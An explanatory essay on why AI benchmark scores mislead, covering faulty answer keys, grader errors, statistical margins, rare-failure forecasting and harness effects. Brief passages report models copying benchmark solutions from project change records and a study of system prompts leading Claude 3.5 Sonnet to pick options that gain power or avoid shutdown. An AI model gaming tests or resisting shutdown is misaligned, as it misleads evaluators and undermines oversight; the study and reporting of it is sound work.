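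Epoch AI took more care than most when it built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with answers that a computer could check. The answers were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess had less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

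Hard items are the likeliest to keep their errors, because few people can check them. If reviewers work independently and builders repair every error that a reviewer notices, then

remaining error rate = e × (1 − r)ᵏ

where e is the share of drafts with an error, r is the chance that one reviewer notices it, and k is the number of reviewers. Suppose that 30 per cent of drafts contain an error and two people review each. If each reviewer notices 80 per cent of errors, about 1 per cent of the finished items are wrong. If each notices only 20 per cent, about 19 per cent are wrong. Any nurse can recalculate a dose of paracetamol in seconds, whereas a FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days, so a reviewer may read the author's solution without solving the problem afresh.

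Trial runs are also less useful for finding errors in the answer key when the items are hard. If ten models all answer 300 mg and the key lists 350 mg, the builder will recheck the key. But the builder learns nothing about the key if the models give ten different answers to a research problem.

People who ran benchmarks complained of such faults well before 2026. Anthropic's 2023 account of its evaluations, which includes the episode with the bias benchmark BBQ, also reports mislabelled and unanswerable questions in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Changing the brackets around the answer options could alter accuracy by about 5 per cent, and one of the company's best engineers needed a week to get BBQ working. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice. The benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation,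 which includes whether other people can run the code. Those criteria show whether builders followed good procedures, but even a benchmark with excellent documentation can have a wrong answer key, and somebody has to check the items one by one to find out.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problem reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 public software projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grading program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set failed before the human repair and passed after it. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the repair, and show whether the patch has broken something else. The model gets the point only if its patch passes every test.

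OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the original tasks were unfair to models, so in 2024 the company asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. The 500 tasks kept became SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part in the review, and Epoch had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining tasks were faulty.

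By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138:

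| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the task did not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the model must change a program that draws diagrams of code so that the diagrams show the type of each variable. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the human programmer chose, but the task description never mentions it, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. Another task is based on a human programmer's fix for three faults in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of the faults, but the tests check all three.

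These 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the full 500. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software, which suggests that it had learned the answer in training.

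The 16.4 per cent is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 59.4 per cent cannot be applied to them, because faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass, they account for about 10 per cent of failures for a model that gets half of the sound items right, and about 34 per cent for a model that gets 90 per cent of them right. Auditing only failures also mostly misses tests that let bad patches through, because those tests produce passes and so would rarely have been among the 138 audited tasks.

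### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, running the tests and searching the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they read the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

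The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But if only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed some of the broken ones. Broken tasks can sometimes be passed. OpenAI's auditors used "broken" to cover four faults: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit something the tests require, instructions that mislead, and tests that check too little. Tests that check too little raise scores because they accept incomplete repairs. The other three faults mostly lower scores.

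Even a model that passed every sound task would have needed many of the others:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks left | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault was that tests checked too little | 30 | 69 |
| Broken tasks passed that this fault cannot explain, at least | 26 | 36 |

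Weak tests therefore explain only part of the excess. A strict test rejects many good solutions, but a model may by chance write the one it accepts, perhaps by following the naming habits in nearby code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models had instead copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The auditors may also have been too harsh in some cases.

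The mixture of faults makes the score hard to interpret. If a share f of the tasks is broken, and a model passes a share T of the sound tasks and G of the broken ones, its score is

S = (1 − f)T + fG

If the published score (S) is 80.3 per cent and 30 per cent of the tasks are broken (f), the model could have passed every broken task and about 72 per cent of the sound ones, or 34 per cent of the broken tasks and all of the sound ones. A buyer would want to know which, but can't tell from the published score.

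OpenAI would gain if these audits discredited the two benchmarks, because its own models are ranked on both and have often trailed on them. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, notes that Anthropic's models led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. However, OpenAI had created one of the benchmarks and recommended the other, so the findings were awkward for it too. Anyone can check OpenAI's published examples from SWE-bench Verified against the public code, and Epoch AI now labels that benchmark "Flawed". Artificial Analysis abandoned SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. The faults are very probably real, but the exact percentages depend on judgements that OpenAI supervised, and an independent audit of a random sample would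 be better evidence.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) pooled 127 runs by various models and found that they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57 per cent) at least once. Epoch extrapolated that unlimited further runs would raise this to at most 70 per cent. It had first estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty, and it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent. To be cautious, it assumed that 10 per cent were faulty and concluded that the remaining 20 per cent were probably too hard for the models of the time.

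That allowance was far too small. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all. In June Epoch released a corrected version, whose changes Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
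| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The early reviewers had found errors in 1 problem in 20, so they evidently missed most of the errors. The table only partly supports the idea that harder items contain more errors. The share of faulty problems was no higher in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers, perhaps because the easier problems were already too hard to check quickly. But Epoch removed 14 per cent of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2 per cent of the others, which suggests that the hardest items are harder to repair.

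Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that, after the correction, all models scored higher but ranked in a similar order. Claude Fable 5, then the leader, scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Fable 5 is much newer than the models in the October estimate, so its score does not show how many of the earlier failures were due to faulty problems.

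Comparing one model's scores on both versions is more informative. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that takes its figures from secondary leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4 and 72.5 per cent on the new one. It attributes most of the rise to the corrections, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The old score is 17 of the 48 private problems and the new one is about 30 of 41, a gain of about 13 problems. Epoch had corrected only 12, so the two runs probably also differed in their settings or by chance. The corrections still seem to have mattered a great deal, and a reader who took the old score as the limit of the model's ability would have badly underestimated it.

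### What each kind of grader misses

A correct question can still receive the wrong mark. Exact-match grading gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing, but it ignores the working, and the program has to recognise every correct form of the answer. It cannot do so if the answer key is in the wrong format, as Desai and colleagues found on one benchmark. FrontierMath avoids some of these errors by having models submit a short program that returns the answer as a number or a mathematical object. Even so, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a faulty grader for one problem, which five configurations of OpenAI's models had solved without getting the point.

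Unit tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as expected. Code passes if it behaves correctly in the cases they cover, even if it fails in other cases or is badly written. To measure what the tests miss, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 tasks from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. They did not know who had written each patch.

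The maintainers approved 68 per cent of those human patches, so METR divided the agents' approval rate by 68 per cent to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests. METR's unadjusted averages imply that the maintainers approved about 37 per cent of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. The same adjustment raises this to 55 per cent, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be accepted.

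The adjustment rests on 47 patches, and the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent. The adjusted figure for the agents would be 68 per cent at the low end of that range and 46 per cent at the high end. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

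Some of the maintainers' objections were about style, but others were that a patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models. Unit tests cannot detect this difference, so the grading error here differs between models and does not cancel out when a buyer compares them.

METR also looked for the opposite mistake, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only 1 of 27 tasks. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding of 82 faulty tasks, because with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent, and because the two teams checked different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a good solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, and a patch that failed a faulty test may also have been bad.

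Human raters can notice things that nobody thought to write a test for, but they disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted, although they rated about 85 per cent of them as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance. They seem to have agreed fairly well on how good a patch was, but less well on how good it had to be to be accepted. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74 per cent of cases.

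An LLM judge can grade free text at a fraction of the cost of an expert. It may miss an error in work it could not have done itself, or reward an answer that merely sounds competent. It may also misapply a criterion, even in a physician-written rubric like HealthBench's. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates are low given that chance alone would produce substantial agreement.

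| Grader | What it can miss | Evidence from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Right answers in another form, and bad working behind a right answer | Five model configurations lost a point to one faulty FrontierMath grader |
| Unit tests | Bad code, and behaviour outside the tested cases | Maintainers approved about 37% of patches that had passed, and 68% of human patches |
| Human raters | Subtle errors, when time is short | GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time |
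| LLM judge | Errors beyond its own ability, and confident nonsense | GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. A hospital testing summaries might reasonably combine the methods, using a program to check that every drug and dose matches the record and a doctor to decide whether anything important is missing.

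Mathematicians can check answers more strictly by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. But the computer cannot tell whether the statement proved is the one people had in mind. When Epoch AI assembled 68 mathematical conjectures for models to attempt, it used AI to translate 18 of them into Lean and warned that the translations might contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related difficulty with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mistake probably doesn't invalidate the result. But the computer checked only the code, so its check does not show that the argument in the paper is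 correct.

### Repairing a benchmark

Benchmark builders can answer much of this criticism by correcting their items, and they have better tools for doing so than in 2023. OpenAI and Epoch both used AI models to search for faults and people to confirm them. Models can now run a task's tests, inspect the surrounding code or work through a problem that few mathematicians have time to solve. But an auditor who relies on one developer's models may correct the items they flag and miss errors that they all overlook. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the human engineers were much more likely than the agents to report tests that check too little.

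Human review takes a lot of work. Making SWE-bench Verified took three reviews of each of 1,699 tasks, or 5,097 in total, and the 2026 audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 more. The review of SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430, and at the end OpenAI had no replacement to recommend. A single audit can also miss faults, since the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified had already passed one.

Publishing an error rate lets readers adjust scores for faulty tasks, and takes less work than fixing them. If 16.4 per cent of tasks were impossible and a model scored 80.9 per cent, it would have passed 80.9/83.6, or about 97 per cent, of the rest. The adjustment fails when models pass some of the faulty tasks, as they did on both coding benchmarks. It also requires an accurate error rate. Epoch's cautious allowance of 10 per cent for FrontierMath was about a quarter of the rate eventually found.

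Epoch's practice with FrontierMath shows how builders can correct a benchmark without confusing its users. Epoch numbers each version and publishes a list of changes. When it found a faulty grader in January 2026, it could easily regrade the models' answers because it had saved them. Another FrontierMath problem was worded incorrectly, so Epoch had to run models on it again. To limit the work, it reran only those that had scored above 10 per cent on Tier 4. After a larger revision, users can't compare a new model's score with an old model's until somebody reruns the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

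Builders also have to decide who may see the questions. The SWE-bench tasks are public, so outsiders were able to find and discuss faults in them, but developers can also train on them. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which protects the others from training but also means most mathematicians cannot check them.

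## How precise a score is, and whether it belongs to the system in use

Even with a perfect answer key, the hospital's two candidates would have scored slightly differently on another set of questions, or on the same questions a day later. The fourth premise is that the gap between 92 and 89 per cent exceeds this chance variation, and that the tested version is the one the hospital will run. Statisticians can estimate chance variation fairly well. Establishing that the tested and installed systems match is harder, and a change in the software around a model can move its score by tens of points.

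### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's measured score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For n independent items, each right or wrong, and a share p of right answers:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

In about 95 per cent of tests, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run score. A score of 80 per cent on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its margin of error is about ±3.5 points. The same score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, has a margin of about ±5.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

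The formula treats the items as a random sample from a larger population of questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this assumption because it lets testers study the skill behind the answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions the builders happened to choose. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The hospital needs generalized accuracy because its patients' cases will differ from the examination questions. But builders rarely draw items at random, and the formula cannot correct for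 the bias this introduces, such as when they choose easier questions.

The usual standard error formula also works badly on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a model gets all of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from about 84 to 100 per cent. The problem affects many domain benchmarks, because benchmarks are often small when experts have to write the items. Few builders in the review by Bean and colleagues estimated uncertainty when they compared models.

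### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the hospital's examination benchmark had 500 questions. If the two models had taken different sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be

SE(A − B) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)²]

This comes to about 1.9 points, for a margin of ±3.6, so a three-point lead could easily be luck. But the models took the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. If b is the share of questions that only model A gets right, and c the share that only model B gets right:

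SE(A − B) = √{[b + c − (b − c)²] / n}

Two invented sets of results, both consistent with scores of 92 and 89 per cent, lead to different conclusions:

| | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly fail on the same questions | 25 | 10 | 3 ± 2.3 points |
| The models often fail on different questions | 40 | 25 | 3 ± 3.1 points |

The lead is statistically significant in the first case and not in the second. A buyer who sees only the two totals cannot tell which case applies, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences and their standard errors. When these are not published, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score on many benchmarks. For the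 hospital, this gives a margin of about 2.6 points, so the higher score probably reflects a real advantage, but the evidence is borderline.

Buyers comparing a whole leaderboard need more caution than those comparing two models. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about two will appear to differ by chance. The top model is also likely to have been lucky. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two models, so testers can check whether scores across the whole group differ by more than chance before comparing pairs.

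### Repeated runs and related questions

A score varies by chance partly because the model's answers differ from run to run. Testers can reduce this variation by running each question several times and averaging the results. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

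Averaging over repeated runs helps most when testers also pair the two models' results item by item. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 items. Wang calculates that if two models get half the items right, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect only a gap of about 11 points or more. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this minimum to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

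A benchmark also needs enough questions to detect a gap that matters. Under one set of assumptions, Miller calculates that it needs 969 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of three points. This assumes that testers have removed all variation between runs. If the system answers each question only once and is marked right or wrong, the assumptions in Miller's next example imply that about 3,900 questions are needed.

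Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, so their failures were concentrated in particular questions. On the fallacies, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A user can learn to avoid questions that a model consistently gets wrong, but inconsistent failures can occur on questions it has answered correctly before.

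A few runs are not enough to predict long streaks of success. A model that succeeds on a task 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of succeeding in all five of five runs, and a tester who sees this might conclude that it never fails. Its chance of succeeding 60 times in a row is less than 5 per cent. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measured this problem on three datasets. When the researchers used the success rate in five runs directly to estimate performance over 60 runs, they were wrong by 13 to 15 points on average. The error fell to between 1 and 7 points when they first estimated how success rates varied across tasks and corrected each result accordingly.

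Items are not independent if they come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss every question on it. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The hospital would likewise overstate the precision of its score if it tested its software on twenty records from each of fifty patients and counted them as a thousand separate cases.

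### Why benchmarks miss rare failures

A benchmark with no failures leaves room for a surprising number of failures in use. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
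|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a test of a thousand items cannot distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails hundreds of times in a million uses. The driver-assistance architect aiming for one failure per 100 million hours would need about 300 million failure-free hours of testing to demonstrate that rate.

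*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 outputs for one version of a model. A test of 1,000 outputs would miss a failure at that rate about 92 per cent of the time, yet a million uses would produce about 80. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models with similar safety scores could differ about tenfold in expected failures at such volumes. The result depended on whether the researchers counted only harmful answers as failures, or also nonsense and answers that should have been refusals.

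The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. All three assumptions can break down:

- Testers may run 100 prompts ten times each and report 1,000 clean trials. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, they have only about 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3 per cent.
- People who want a harmful answer look for prompts that work and share them. Their attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use, so the failure rate among them can be far higher than the limit.
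- A grader that notices only half of the failures doubles the limit, to 6/n.
- A developer who fixes each failure and then reports only the clean trials that followed has tested the final version less than the total suggests.

Failures in use may also be clustered. If 3,000 failures are expected in a million uses, they could be spread evenly over a year, or most could affect patients with one rare disease.

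A developer also has to decide when to stop testing. An ordinary 95 per cent limit holds for a test whose length the tester fixed in advance. A tester who instead checks the result after every trial and stops at the first reassuring figure has many chances to stop on a lucky run of results. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a limit that remains valid however often the tester checks.

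Li and colleagues' limit applies to the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind of failure, because developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they have already seen. It builds on a 1953 method for estimating how many animals belong to species that nobody has yet caught. In its simplest form, that method estimates the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. On records of real coding agents, the new limit was tighter than the one from the older method, even though the older method did not allow for repeated checking. Li and colleagues assume that test sessions are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as deployment. One extension allows for known differences in the mix, and another allows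 for mistakes by an LLM judge. The limit does not measure how serious the next new failure would be.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can get more information from each prompt by estimating how close it came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures in much larger sets of prompts than they had tested. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe in a single run, but a tester can still measure its probability, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. The forecast then takes four steps:

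1. Estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour for each test prompt.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The line then predicts about a 1 in 50 chance for the worst prompt in 100,000.

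The team tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time when it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. Across all the settings for predicting the worst prompt, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. Forecasts this imprecise could still warn a developer that a behaviour absent from the test will probably appear after release, though they would be useless for pricing insurance. Since a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

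Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in deployment come from the same source as test prompts, and that attackers do not adjust their prompts to the model's answers. Their largest comparisons covered three orders of magnitude, while deployed models handle billions of queries. Sampling many answers to every prompt also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the computation by concentrating on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. They identify these from the model's internal activity, which a hospital that buys access to a commercial model normally cannot see.

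### How the setup changes a score

Testers also make many choices about how to run a benchmark. In a newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard, researchers at Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and found differences in the prompts and in the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. When they ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with several of these settings, its average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by the same amount when the settings stayed the same. The range is therefore a better example of chance variation than of the effect of setup, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents it as the latter. Developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond also mostly agree with Epoch AI's independent runs, so the setup seems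 to matter little for current models on a simple multiple-choice test.

Scores for agents are especially sensitive to the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, because with 500 tasks the margin of error on the difference between two scores is only about 6 points, even in an unpaired comparison. Switching scaffolds can also change the gap between two models' scores, because scaffolds affect weaker models more. Epoch AI recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much an agent can do.

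The company that runs the model can make a larger difference. Anyone with enough computers can run an open model, so many firms, known as providers, sell access to one. According to The Decoder, which took the figures from Epoch's charts, GLM-4.6 scored about 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40 per cent through others. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and others rejected requests because there were too many. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed similarly at all three reasoning levels.

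If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do when it publishes scores. This exaggerates the differences between copies of the model, but it is closer to what a customer experiences, because a doctor whose summary stops halfway has the same problem whether the model or the provider was at fault.

Testers sometimes leave out items as well. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its infrastructure. If a model passes 70 per cent of those 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from about 67 to 71 per cent.

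### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness on the same private games.

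The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long conversation into a shorter version, which OpenAI calls compaction. The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains little of the gap:

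| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort greatly affected the score when the model kept only its notes, but had almost no effect when the harness preserved the model's earlier work.

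*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and recommends that testers use them too. The company benefits from higher scores, but it is right that a test without these settings measures a different system from the one its customers use.

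ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. A business that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's products would learn more from the Provider Adapter result, although its work may have little in common with puzzle games. An integrator whose own software discards the model's reasoning may get results closer to the Standard one.

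Mixing scores from different harnesses produces a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated claim, which TNW had itself published, that Astra scored 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement was still very large, but the 99.9 per cent reflected both a better model and a different test.

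### Matching the tested system to the deployed one

The medical examination tested the model alone, but the hospital will run it with the vendor's additions, any of which can change how it performs. One addition is a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request.

System prompts can change a model's behaviour as well as its tone. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of them for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then tested how the prompts affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers in multiple-choice scenarios where one option would either give the model more power or keep it from being switched off. They could forecast fairly well how often a new prompt would lead the model to choose such an option, even when none of the prompts in their test sample had done so. A developer who tests a few system prompts may therefore miss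 the unusual one that a customer writes. The evidence comes from artificial questions, which may not predict what the model would do in a real job.

Tools can give a model abilities it lacks on its own. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness where it could run its own code, the model wrote maze solvers and other programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, so they would not apply to a product in which the model can't run code.

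Safeguards usually take abilities away. For example, a filter may block an emergency doctor's question about a lethal dose. Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to learn what a model could do if somebody got past them. That result is useful to a regulator considering the worst case, but it may differ greatly from what an ordinary user sees.

The system in use can also come to differ from the one tested after the purchase, when the vendor updates the model or changes its instructions. Sometimes the two differ from the start, as when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard that differed from the one it released. In March 2026, NIST researchers described a growing need to monitor AI systems in real settings, in addition to evaluating them before deployment. The hospital could do some of this monitoring by rerunning the system on a fixed set of its own records after each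 update. Suppose 14 summaries that used to be acceptable now fail, and 4 that used to fail are now acceptable. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the managers would have good reason to call the vendor.

A reader can judge whether a published score applies to a particular product only if the report describes the tested system in enough detail:

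| What the report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the test | The vendor has since replaced the model |
| System prompt, temperature and reasoning effort | The product uses a cheaper setting |
| Scaffold, tools and handling of long conversations | The buyer's own software discards what the model has worked out |
| Provider and type of connection | Another provider cuts answers short |
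| Which safeguards were on | The product refuses questions that the tested model answered |
| Benchmark version, omitted items and treatment of technical errors | Two scores with the same name come from different tests |
| Runs per item, standard error and any grouping of items | A lead that is due to chance looks real |
| Result for each item | Nobody can make a paired comparison |

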